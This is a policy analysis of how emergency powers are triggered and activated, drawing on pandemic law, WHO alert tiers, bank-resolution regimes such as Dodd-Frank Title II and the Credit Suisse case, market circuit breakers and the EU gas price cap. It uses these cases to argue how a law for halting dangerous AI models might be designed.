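The federal government's best-known court defeat during the pandemic concerned Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which health officials can use without an emergency declaration. It lets them make rules to stop diseases from spreading between states, including rules for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and "other measures" they judge necessary.

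In March 2020, Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from rental homes with certain federal support. In September, after that ban had expired, the CDC used section 361 to impose a broader one. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants would move into crowded housing and spread the virus. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times.

Landlords challenged the ban, but in June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court left it in place by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh thought the ban was unlawful but cast the fifth vote to keep it because it was due to expire within weeks. He wrote that any further extension would need new legislation. Congress did not pass any, and on August 3 the CDC issued a new ban for counties with high transmission, which covered most of the country.

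On August 26, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Court voted six to three to allow landlords to resume evictions. The majority read "other measures" in light of the examples that precede the phrase in the statute, all of which act directly on the disease. It wrote that finding power over the nation's rental market in such a provision "strains credulity", and that Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the phrase was broad enough to cover the eviction ban and that the Court should not decide such a question without full briefing while infections were rising.

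The case was about statutory interpretation, so it does not affect *Field* or *Hampton*. Congress could have authorized the same ban in plain words. Relying on a catch-all clause would be risky in AI law too. An order to halt a leading developer's models would also have vast economic significance, and a court could reject it if the statute allowed only "other necessary measures". The CDC's timing probably also weakened its position, since it issued the August ban after a justice in the majority had said that Congress needed to act.

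### State legislatures after 2020

States have their own emergency laws, and governors and health officials used them to order most of the closures and mask mandates. Starting in 2021, many legislatures cut these powers back.

The most careful count comes from the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) at Temple University, which surveyed the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It found that by May 20, 2022, 21 states had in effect at least one law, passed since January 1, 2021, that limited the emergency orders of a governor, a state health agency or a state health official. *New Legal Mapping Method Highlights Recent Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, by the center's lead analyst, Moran-McCabe (2022), had earlier reported 19 states as of November 5, 2021, so most of the change came within the first year.

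The number counts states, so a state with a minor procedural limit counts as much as one with a severe limit. The number also leaves out laws that restrict only county or city health officers. A Kaiser Health News review from September 2021, republished by Medical Xpress (2021), used broader categories. It found at least 16 states that had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and at least 17 that had banned vaccine mandates or passports or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid. The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

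Some of the laws moved decisions to legislators or local elected politicians. A reasonable argument for this is that a governor who rules by emergency order for a year is doing what is normally a legislature's work. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) objects mainly to how legislatures made the change. It calls the laws reactive and piecemeal, and warns that many will weaken everyday public-health work as well as the response to the next pandemic.

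The count does not prove that heavy use caused the cuts, since party politics shaped both the orders and the reaction to them. But the sequence is a warning for AI law. The legislators who limited these powers were reacting to the last emergency, and their limits will bind officials in the next one, which may be deadlier. Limits written before anyone has used a power might at least be less partisan.

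### The World Health Organization's alarm

Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event risks spreading disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. A committee of experts advises on the decision. The Director-General then issues recommendations on matters such as screening and travel, but governments are free to ignore them.

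Until recently, WHO's international emergency declaration had only one level. In January 2020, WHO's expert committee on the new coronavirus could not agree on whether WHO should declare an emergency. The committee complained of the system's "restrictive binary nature" and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. With a single level, officials who are unsure must either say nothing or issue the strongest warning, and governments can't tell from the declaration whether an outbreak threatens one region or the whole world.

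The Director-General declared the emergency a week later, on January 30. This was the highest level of alarm then available, according to *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, a February 2026 WHO statement on allAfrica. Many governments still did little until March 11, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning under the treaty at the time.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a "pandemic emergency" tier above the existing alarm, the public health emergency of international concern. The new tier requires a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or at high risk of doing so. The disease must also call for a stronger, coordinated international response. In 2020, the World Health Organization's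 emergency committee on COVID-19 had wanted a tier below the existing alarm, and an official who is unsure about an early outbreak still has no formal intermediate step.

The first major test came in May 2026, with an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The WHO Director-General declared an international emergency but determined that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). He consulted the two countries first but acted before convening the expert committee, and he told reporters that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). This saved time but removed an outside check on the initial decision.

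By November 17, the Congolese outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The expert committee held its third meeting that day, and the Director-General followed its advice to keep the international emergency in place. Separate grades let WHO treat the epidemic as extremely serious without suggesting that it was another COVID-19. However, distant governments may take the lower grade as permission to do little. A graded alarm also does not prevent outbreaks. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, count the lack of "deep prevention" among the main shortcomings of the 2005 rules.

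In July 2025, the United States formally rejected the amendments that created the new tier, and Italy rejected them too. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, presented the American rejection as a defense of Americans in the international system. The American objection was largely about sovereignty, even though WHO cannot compel a government to follow its recommendations under either tier. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* shows the amendments in force for 184 of the 197 states that are parties to the treaty.

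## Powers to wind down a failing financial company

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the U.S. government rescued the insurer AIG for fear of a second collapse. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could take over a failing bank that held insured deposits, but no federal agency had a comparable power over an investment bank or the parent company of a large financial group. Congress created this power in July 2010 with Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Orderly Liquidation Authority. It lets the government seize such a company, keep its essential business running, and make its shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

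Title II requires two boards, the Treasury Secretary and sometimes a court to act before it can be used, whereas a health secretary can declare an emergency alone. No Treasury Secretary had used Title II by April 2024, when the FDIC published a detailed account of how the agency would use it. Bank failures in 2023 tested similar powers in several countries, including Switzerland, which had a plan ready for signature but declined to use it.

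### From recommendation to receivership

Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, the process starts with a written recommendation, which the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each approve by two-thirds of the members then serving. For a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) votes in place of the FDIC. The recommendation must explain, among other things, why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate.

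The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the president, must then make seven findings:

- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure under ordinary insolvency law would seriously harm financial stability in the United States.
- No viable private alternative can prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability.
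- Using Title II would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness.
- A regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that is subject to a conversion order.
- The company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

This is multi-key activation, which means that several separate bodies must agree before a power becomes active. The third finding also makes Title II a last resort by law, because the Secretary may be unable to make that finding if a healthy bank offers to buy the failing company. Congress therefore intended Title II to go unused in some cases.

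If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. The outline in the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Title II–Orderly Liquidation Authority* indicates that Section 207 protects directors from liability for consenting. If the directors refuse, the Secretary files a petition under seal in the federal district court in Washington, and the U.S. Code gives the court 24 hours to decide.

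The company may oppose the petition at a confidential hearing. But the judge reviews only the first and last findings on the list, and may reject them only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", a standard the government can easily meet. If the judge rejects them, the Secretary can correct the petition and refile it immediately. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court may suspend the receivership in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition risks up to five years in prison.

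The secrecy is justified because news of the petition would start a run on the company, but it also excludes nearly everyone who stands to lose. Merrill's *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, a law-review article on the constitutional objections, describes creditors who might recover only liquidation value and managers who might lose their jobs or face personal liability. The court also never reviews the finding about financial stability, the most speculative of the seven.

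A judge can plausibly check within a day whether a company can pay its debts, because the company keeps accounts. An AI law that copied the 24-hour rule would need a fact that a judge could check as quickly. Whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe is much harder to determine overnight.

Once the FDIC is receiver, it must remove the managers responsible for the company's condition and try to recover pay they should not have kept. It prefers to seize only the parent company and move the parent's assets into a temporary "bridge" company while the subsidiaries stay open. The receivership ends after three years, though the FDIC can extend it by one year, and by a second if the Secretary agrees. Any further extension is only for finishing lawsuits. Unlike a public-health declaration, a receivership cannot be renewed indefinitely.

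Congress receives written notice within 24 hours of the appointment. The FDIC must report within 60 days on its plan, its actions and the expected costs, publish the report online, and update it at least every quarter. GAO must review every use of the power.

### The limit on borrowing

A company in receivership still needs cash, since its customers and trading partners will withdraw whatever they can. The FDIC raises this money through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, borrowing from the Treasury when it needs to. Congress therefore did not have to fill the fund in advance, which it had failed to do for the older public-health fund. The FDIC repays the loan from the company's assets and, if those fall short, from charges on other large financial companies. Title II forbids using taxpayers' money to cover losses.

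The eCFR's *Maximum obligation limitation* caps the FDIC's debt for each company. For the first 30 days, the cap is 10 percent of the company's total assets, according to its latest financial statement. After that, or sooner if the FDIC finishes valuing the company, the cap rises to 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The cap protects the Treasury, but it is lowest in the first days, when a run is usually fastest.

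### Preparation inside the company

Regulators cannot learn in a single weekend how a global bank operates, so the law makes banks do much of the preparation in advance. In the United States, the largest banking groups must file resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how they could fail in an orderly way. These plans assume ordinary bankruptcy, and the FDIC does its own planning for Title II. Insured banks with at least $100 billion in assets file separate plans with the FDIC.

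Switzerland divides the work of dealing with a failing financial company among three plans. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, a report by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA on the collapse of Credit Suisse, describes each plan.

| Plan | Who prepares it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | The bank, with FINMA's approval | How the bank would stabilize itself without government help |
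| Emergency plan | The bank, with FINMA's review | How Swiss deposits, loans and payments would continue if the group were about to fail |
| Resolution plan | FINMA | How FINMA would restructure or liquidate the whole group |

This planning also changed the banks' structure. Credit Suisse moved its Swiss deposits, short-term loans and payment services into a separate company with its own banking license, so that these could keep running if the rest of the group failed.

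Large banks must also issue debt that regulators can write down or convert into shares, a process called bail-in. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded with 80 in deposits, 15 in bail-in bonds and 5 in shares. If it loses 8, the shareholders lose their 5 and the bondholders lose 3. The regulator converts the remaining 12 of bonds into new shares. The bank now has assets of 92, deposits of 80 and shares worth 12, so it has more capital than before the loss, at no cost to depositors or the government.

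The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, set a standard for such debt in 2015. Its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review of the first large-scale test of the international resolution rules, shows that much of the preparation took place inside Credit Suisse. FINMA had required the bank to build systems that could produce up-to-date valuations within five days. These systems helped FINMA cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution to five days, down from between seven and ten.

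A regulator could hardly have done this alone. Only about seven full-time staff in FINMA's recovery and resolution division worked on the two largest Swiss banks, while Credit Suisse had about 50,000 employees and more than 1,100 companies. The bank also bore most of the cost, through its reorganization, its reporting systems and the interest on its bonds. An AI law could likewise make developers build and pay for the means to shut down their own systems.

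Under this arrangement, a plan can satisfy a regulator and still fail. A report from the House Financial Services Committee (2014) predicted that living wills would be "unworkable in the midst of a financial crisis". Credit Suisse earned full marks for its resolution planning months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). FINMA (2023) later admitted that the bank could not carry out as intended some recovery plan measures that FINMA had reviewed and approved. It promised to check more closely whether such measures would work, and to plan for faster bank runs.

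### The American failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning, but regulators closed the bank first.

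The Financial Stability Board found that SVB and the authorities were both poorly prepared. The bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and when the run began it lacked the arrangements to borrow quickly. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB, three months before its first plan was due.

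Title II excludes insured banks, so it did not apply to either bank. The FDIC had separate powers over them, but it normally had to choose the method that cost the deposit insurance fund least. For SVB, this initially meant protecting only insured deposits in full. Customers with larger balances would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the rest.

By Sunday, March 12, officials feared that uninsured depositors would flee other banks too. They used a systemic risk exception to the least-cost rule, which let the FDIC protect every depositor at SVB and Signature. The exception requires approval from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board, and the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president. The same officials decide whether to use Title II, and they approved this exception within a weekend. Requiring several approvals therefore need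 not prevent fast action, at least when the officials know the procedure and agree about the danger.

Practice also helped. FDIC staff had run exercises on hypothetical failures and focused on setting up bridge banks. They knew their roles, and other agencies understood the process. The FDIC set up bridge banks for SVB and Signature, replaced their managers, and sold most of Signature's deposits within one week and all of SVB's deposits and loans within two weeks.

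Protecting the uninsured deposits cost an estimated $15.8 billion, which the FDIC had to recover from the banking industry. Shareholders lost their investments, but the decision may lead large depositors to expect similar protection next time. Customers of a small failed bank might not receive it.

When First Republic Bank failed on May 1, officials did not use the exception. The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase the same day, at an estimated cost to itself of $13 billion. These three cases are weak evidence of whether American officials would hesitate to use Title II, since they had older powers that fit the banks better.

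### Why Switzerland did not use its plan

Credit Suisse is a much better test, because the authorities had months of warning and had prepared a resolution. Customers began withdrawing money in October 2022, at up to CHF 15 billion a day, and the Swiss authorities started meeting at least weekly. FINMA valued the bank in November and again in March, and worked through the legal details with American and British regulators.

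A second run began on March 15, 2023, after the bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. By Sunday, March 19, FINMA had the restructuring orders ready for signature. Foreign regulators had received near-final drafts the day before and said they were ready to support the plan.

FINMA would have replaced the chair, wiped out the shareholders and the holders of the riskiest bonds (AT1 bonds), and converted the bail-in bonds into shares. These steps would have raised the bank's capital by about CHF 73 billion. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what a large bank normally holds.

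The government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other global bank. Credit Suisse shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion, while AT1 bondholders lost about CHF 16 billion. In a resolution, the shareholders would have lost everything too. The government issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. It also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS absorbed the first CHF 5 billion. UBS ended this guarantee in August without using it.

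FINMA gives several reasons for choosing a merger over a restructuring. It thought that a private solution was generally more proportionate and that a takeover would restore confidence immediately. It also reasoned that a failed merger would have left the bail-in bonds intact to protect other creditors, but a failed restructuring would have left only bankruptcy. Mergers were also familiar, whereas a bail-in was "untested on this scale". According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank.

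The Financial Stability Board's explanation is similar but more favorable to the resolution plan. The Board says the Swiss authorities worried about imposing losses on bondholders while markets were volatile, and doubted that customers would trust a restructured Credit Suisse on its own. It still concludes that the plan could have been carried out and that the international framework is sound. The Board has an interest in this conclusion because it wrote the framework, and it consulted the authorities involved for the review.

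Other evidence gives more reason to doubt that the plan would have worked. American investors held a significant portion of the bail-in bonds, and American law would have treated the conversion into shares as a sale of securities, so the bank would have had to register it or rely on an exemption that the SEC does not confirm in advance. FINMA had found an approach that it expected to comply, but SEC staff still saw legal difficulties. In *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), Switzerland's independent Expert Group on Banking Stability called it an "open question" whether the plan could have worked. Yet most of the foreign officials and private institutions the group interviewed thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably lower than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry believed.

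The plan also solved only part of the problem. Bail-in gives a bank more capital but no cash, and Credit Suisse was running out of cash because its customers had lost trust in it. The Swiss National Bank had also prepared for a different kind of crisis. The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023) reports that the central bank's stress scenarios assumed a shock to the wider economy, whereas Credit Suisse's own misconduct and poor risk management had caused this crisis.

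Any solution therefore needed large public loans. Swiss law had no permanent arrangement for the government to guarantee central-bank loans to a bank in resolution. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such a backstop in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank had wanted one by 2018. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Swiss government did not settle the main features of a bill until spring 2022. In March 2023 the government had to create the backstop by emergency decree, which it could do quickly because officials had already worked out the details.

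The central bank made up to CHF 250 billion available to Credit Suisse and UBS. Title II initially limits loans to 10 percent of a company's assets, which would have been only about CHF 53 billion for a company with Credit Suisse's assets at the end of 2022. The comparison is rough, because banks inside an American group could also borrow from the Federal Reserve, but it suggests that Title II's own funding might be tight in a fast run.

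The committee also found that published capital figures were an unreliable warning. In 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse's main banking company an accounting concession. Without it, the company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. A power triggered by official measurements can therefore become available too late if the regulator has agreed to a generous way of measuring.

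### Where officials did use the power

The European Union used its resolution power on Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, in June 2017. After a run on deposits, the European Central Bank concluded that Popular was failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU's agency for failing banks, cancelled the bank's shares and AT1 bonds and converted the next class of bonds into shares. It then sold the whole bank to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for one euro. Popular opened as usual the next morning. Investors sued, but the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2022.

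Britain did something similar with SVB's subsidiary in March 2023. The Bank of England had planned to put the subsidiary into an ordinary insolvency procedure if it failed, because it was small and provided no critical services. Customers withdrew about 30 percent of its deposits within five or six hours on Friday, March 10, and the Bank announced that insolvency would follow. Buyers came forward over the weekend. On Monday, the Bank used its resolution powers to transfer the company to HSBC for one pound and write off its riskiest debt.

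These cases show that officials are sometimes willing to use the legal power. In both, they overrode shareholders and imposed losses on investors within days. But they had a strong buyer for the bank, as the Swiss authorities did with UBS. None of these authorities had to do what the Credit Suisse plan required, which was to reopen a large, recapitalized bank on its own and wait to see whether customers returned. Credit Suisse was also much larger and more international than Popular.

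### Two explanations for non-use

One explanation is that officials avoid untested tools in a crisis. The Swiss evidence for this is strong because it includes the decision-makers' own reasons. Their choice was also defensible, because the takeover calmed markets and, according to Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, the parliamentary inquiry confirmed that it was better than the alternatives. But if every government makes the same choice, no one will learn whether resolution works for a global bank, and the next government will have the same reason to avoid it.

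The other explanation is that a credible threat changes behavior, so officials rarely have to carry it out. FINMA says it would have imposed the restructuring that Sunday if the banks had not agreed to merge. Credit Suisse's directors therefore had to compare a merger that paid their shareholders CHF 3 billion with a restructuring that would have left them nothing. This probably made a deal easier to reach, so the unused plan still had some value.

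The evidence that the threat improved the bank's conduct beforehand is much weaker. From 2018 to 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and found 382 points that required action, but the bank never solved its underlying problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* describes a more encouraging example, in which American regulators released AIG and GE Capital from stricter supervision after the companies had changed. But that supervision was a continuous burden the companies could escape by changing, whereas liquidation was a remote possibility.

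The first explanation fits the Swiss decision better, while the second helps explain why the merger succeeded. Neither explains much about Title II, which officials may not have needed since 2010. The threat will also become less effective if companies come to expect a rescue. Switzerland can't repeat its solution, since no other large Swiss bank remains to buy UBS.

Officials with an untested power to halt an AI model would probably look for an equivalent of a bank merger, such as a voluntary pause by the developer. A credible threat of an order could make such a pause easier to negotiate. But a profitable developer could keep negotiating while its model ran, without the Monday-morning deadline facing a bank that has run out of cash. A legislature could set a deadline by which officials must either issue the order or publish their reasons for not doing so.

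Exercises would also need to include the people who make the final decision. FINMA's staff had drafted the orders and briefed foreign regulators, but the government still preferred a takeover. The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities rehearse decisions as well as procedures. In an AI exercise, a minister or cabinet secretary would have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to sign an order against a named company.

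## How triggers are written and who activates them

Swiss officials had the orders for Credit Suisse ready and chose not to sign them. Under some laws, officials have no such choice, because the power takes effect once a published number crosses a threshold. Under others, it depends entirely on one person's opinion, and many laws fall in between.

| Trigger | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to abuse |
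|---|---|---|---|
| An official's judgment | As fast as the official is willing to act | Low, since companies must guess what the official will think | Weak, since the same person can act too readily or refuse to act |
| A finding on listed facts | Slower, since someone must collect and write up the evidence | Fair, since companies can read the list | Better, since a court can compare the finding with the list |
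| A number that activates the power by itself | Fastest | High | Strong against officials, weaker against companies that can influence or avoid the number |

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act relies on the health secretary's judgment, so it can be used for an emergency that nobody foresaw. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires seven factual findings, which a judge can check, but whoever writes such a list has to guess what form the emergency will take.

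A numeric trigger doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act, but it needs a number that measures the danger. Stock exchanges have one that updates every second. No comparable measurement shows that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. The thresholds in AI bills identify the models a law covers and are of little use for judging whether an emergency has begun.

### Stock-exchange circuit breakers

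On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The next year, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which stop trading across the whole market after a steep fall. The current version measures the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
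|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20 percent | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

A computer system compares each new value of the index with the three levels. When the index crosses one, the system sends a message and the exchanges halt trading in every stock without needing an official's approval.

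The 7 percent breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the time of each halt to the second.

| Date | Start of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12 percent |
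| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2 percent |

On March 16, the halt came one second after the market opened. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, relied on staff who heard about the halt on a conference call. It stopped about a minute later, after roughly 4,400 more contracts had traded.

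The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, which DerivSource republished, also found that returns stabilized on average. Both groups represent the industry that runs the circuit breakers. Some of the calm might have returned without the halts, but nobody can test this because the same four days can't be rerun.

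A common worry about numeric triggers is a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push the price down to the trigger. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited some evidence of this from China and wanted to raise the first American trigger from 7 to 10 percent. The Working Group found no sign of the effect at 7 or 13 percent. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07 percent but did not reach the first trigger. On all four days when trading was halted, the index fell further after trading resumed but did not reach 13 percent. This evidence is reassuring but covers only a few days, and the group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, which has never been reached.

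The trigger levels have needed repeated correction. The first circuit breakers used fixed falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12 and 19 percent of the index in 1988. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the levels to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the breakers first stopped trading that October, 350 points was only 4.54 percent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

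The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest at 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, so trading never stopped. The present thresholds date from 2012.

The original trigger became badly outdated during the nine years in which it never operated. Percentage triggers solved part of the problem because they adjust as the market grows. A fixed compute threshold in an AI law would also become outdated if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

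Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) describes both automatic and discretionary powers to stop trading. An AI law could also combine the two, with numerical triggers for the few measurable dangers and judgment for the rest.

### The European gas price cap

European gas prices had stayed between €5 and €35 per megawatt-hour for a decade. In August 2022, after Russia had cut supplies, they rose above €180. EU governments responded that December with a price cap, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2578* (2022). It would take effect only if two conditions held at once:

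- The price of gas for delivery in the following month exceeded €180 for three working days. The law used the price at the Title Transfer Facility (TTF), a Dutch trading hub that many European contracts follow.
- Over the same days, the TTF price was €35 above a reference price. This was an average based mainly on the price of liquefied natural gas, which ships carry around the world.

The second condition distinguished a European problem from a global shortage. If gas became expensive everywhere, a cap in Europe would lead sellers to ship it to other buyers.

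If the TTF price stood at €200 for three working days while the reference price was €150, the EU's energy regulator, ACER, would publish a notice that night. From the next day, exchanges could not accept orders above €185, which is the reference price plus €35. If the reference price were €180 instead, the gap would be only €20 and the limit would not take effect.

Neither ACER nor the European Commission had to decide anything for the cap to begin. It would last at least 20 working days and then end automatically once the reference price had stayed below €145 for three working days. Stopping it sooner could involve more judgment, because the Commission had to suspend it at any time if it threatened gas supplies, flows between member states or financial stability. This is sensible when the number might be wrong, because the cap can start quickly and still be corrected soon after.

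The law's thresholds were based on the summer of 2022, when the TTF price exceeded the reference prices by about €35 on average. ACER's *Market Correction Mechanism Effects Assessment Report* (2023) adds that the exact thresholds were set in political negotiations. By the time the cap could operate, on February 15, 2023, the crisis had eased. From the law's adoption to late February, the TTF price ranged from €50 to €105, and the average gap was about €5. Governments extended the law once. It expired on January 31, 2025, and ACER's *Market Correction Mechanism* confirms that the cap was "never activated".

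EU law required ACER and the financial-markets regulator, ESMA, to study the cap's effects by March 1, 2023. Neither found a significant effect that it could clearly attribute to the cap. ACER credited the fall in prices to mild weather, lower demand, full storage and plentiful imports. But ESMA's data ended before the cap could first operate, and ACER's ended two weeks after that date, so neither study covered the remaining 23 months.

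Companies had still begun to prepare. ESMA's *Effects Assessment of the impact of the market correction mechanism* (2023) reports that "avoidance mechanisms have started to materialise". The exchange company ICE also listed its TTF contracts in London, where the cap did not apply. Its competitor EEX told customers they could trade identical contracts on another of its venues, which was inside the EU but exempt. ESMA warned that trading could quickly move to such venues if prices approached the limit. Exchange operators told ACER that activity on the capped markets could drop sharply near €180, and some market participants feared a magnet effect around that price.

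The idle cap therefore did little measurable good or harm in its first weeks, but it gave companies time to arrange a way around it. An AI developer that could read a numeric trigger years in advance might keep a model just below it or move training abroad. A trigger that depends on official judgment is harder to plan around. A drafter who prefers a number would need to cover the obvious substitutes from the start. EU governments chose not to cover private trades because those trades would be hard to monitor.

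### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds if real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, one month out of 120 contains a real emergency. An alarm has a 90 percent chance of sounding in that month and a 2 percent chance of sounding in each of the 119 quiet months.

On average, the alarm produces 0.9 real activations (0.90 × 1) and 2.38 false ones (0.02 × 119), so about 27 percent of activations are real (0.9 ÷ 3.28). An official who activated the power whenever the alarm sounded would usually be wrong, even though the alarm is rarely wrong in any given month.

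Suppose the law requires two such alarms to sound in the same month, and that they are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The chance that both sound is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 percent, in the real emergency and 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, in a quiet month. That gives about 0.05 false activations over the whole period. About 94 percent of activations are then real, but the chance of missing the emergency rises from 10 to 19 percent.

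Other rules give different results with the same alarms.

| Rule | Chance of catching the emergency | Expected false activations | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 percent | 2.38 | 27 percent |
| Both of two alarms | 81 percent | 0.05 | 94 percent |
| Either of two alarms | 99 percent | 4.71 | 17 percent |
| Any two of three alarms | 97 percent | 0.14 | 87 percent |

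Requiring the second alarm prevents about 2.3 false activations but adds 0.09 missed emergencies, so it is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does less than about 26 times as much harm as a false activation. A long halt to a leading company's models would be expensive, but an AI catastrophe might well do more than 26 times as much harm. Requiring two of three alarms looks like the best rule in the table, since it catches more emergencies than one alarm and still avoids most false activations.

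All of these gains depend on the two alarms erring independently, which real alarms seldom do. If the two always sound together, the second adds nothing. Suppose instead that when the first alarm sounds falsely, the second has an even chance of doing so too. Both then sound in 1 percent of quiet months, or 1.19 times on average over the period. If the chance of catching the emergency stays at 81 percent, only about 40 percent of activations are real.

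When two checks on a trigger fail together, it is usually because they rely on the same source. The gas cap had two conditions, but both used the TTF price, so a distorted TTF price could have satisfied both. The Working Group recommended that a separate entity calculate the S&P 500 as a backup. This would protect against a computer fault but not against wrong share prices, because both calculations would use the same prices.

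Two agencies that assess an AI model might rely on the same incident report from the developer, consult the same few experts, or hesitate to contradict each other. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring different kinds of evidence, such as the developer's logs, an outside evaluator's tests, and reports from the victims of an attack.

### Who holds the keys

An alarm only reports a danger. Unless the trigger is automatic, somebody still has to decide, and the law must say who.

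A single minister, such as the health secretary under section 319, can activate emergency powers fastest, and the public knows whom to blame. But one person can also refuse for political reasons, or use the powers against a company that has annoyed the government.

Multi-key activation makes such abuse harder, because an official with a bad motive must persuade the others, but it also gives each official a veto. If three officials would each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the time, independently, at least one would block the power in 27 percent of real emergencies. Requiring several officials to agree need not cause delay, as the American bank votes of March 2023 showed. Vacancies are another risk for a power that may go unused for decades. Title II counts only the board members serving at the time, so an empty seat does not count as a vote against.

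An independent body is better at establishing facts than at weighing them against the harm a shutdown would cause. ACER would have compared published prices with a formula, a task suited to an unelected agency. An order to stop a frontier model would require a judgment about how much risk the public should accept, and an elected government has a better claim to make that judgment.

A legislature has the best claim to activate emergency powers, but it is usually too slow to make the first decision. It may also not be in session, which is why Congress passed the embargo law of 1794. Legislators are better placed to decide whether an emergency should continue.

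The most promising arrangement for a severe AI order seems to be to require two approvals, each on a different question. A technical body would certify the facts, and a minister would decide whether they justify the order. This avoids putting the same question to two politicians, or to two agencies that have read the same briefing. The technical body would still need protection from the minister, who might otherwise appoint members willing to certify whatever the government wants.

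### Graded levels

An official whose only option is to declare a full emergency has a reason to wait. The World Health Organization had this problem in 2020 because its alarm had only one level. Graded levels allow a less drastic first step. If that step only increases monitoring, a false alarm does little harm, and the law can let one alarm activate it while requiring more evidence for anything severe.

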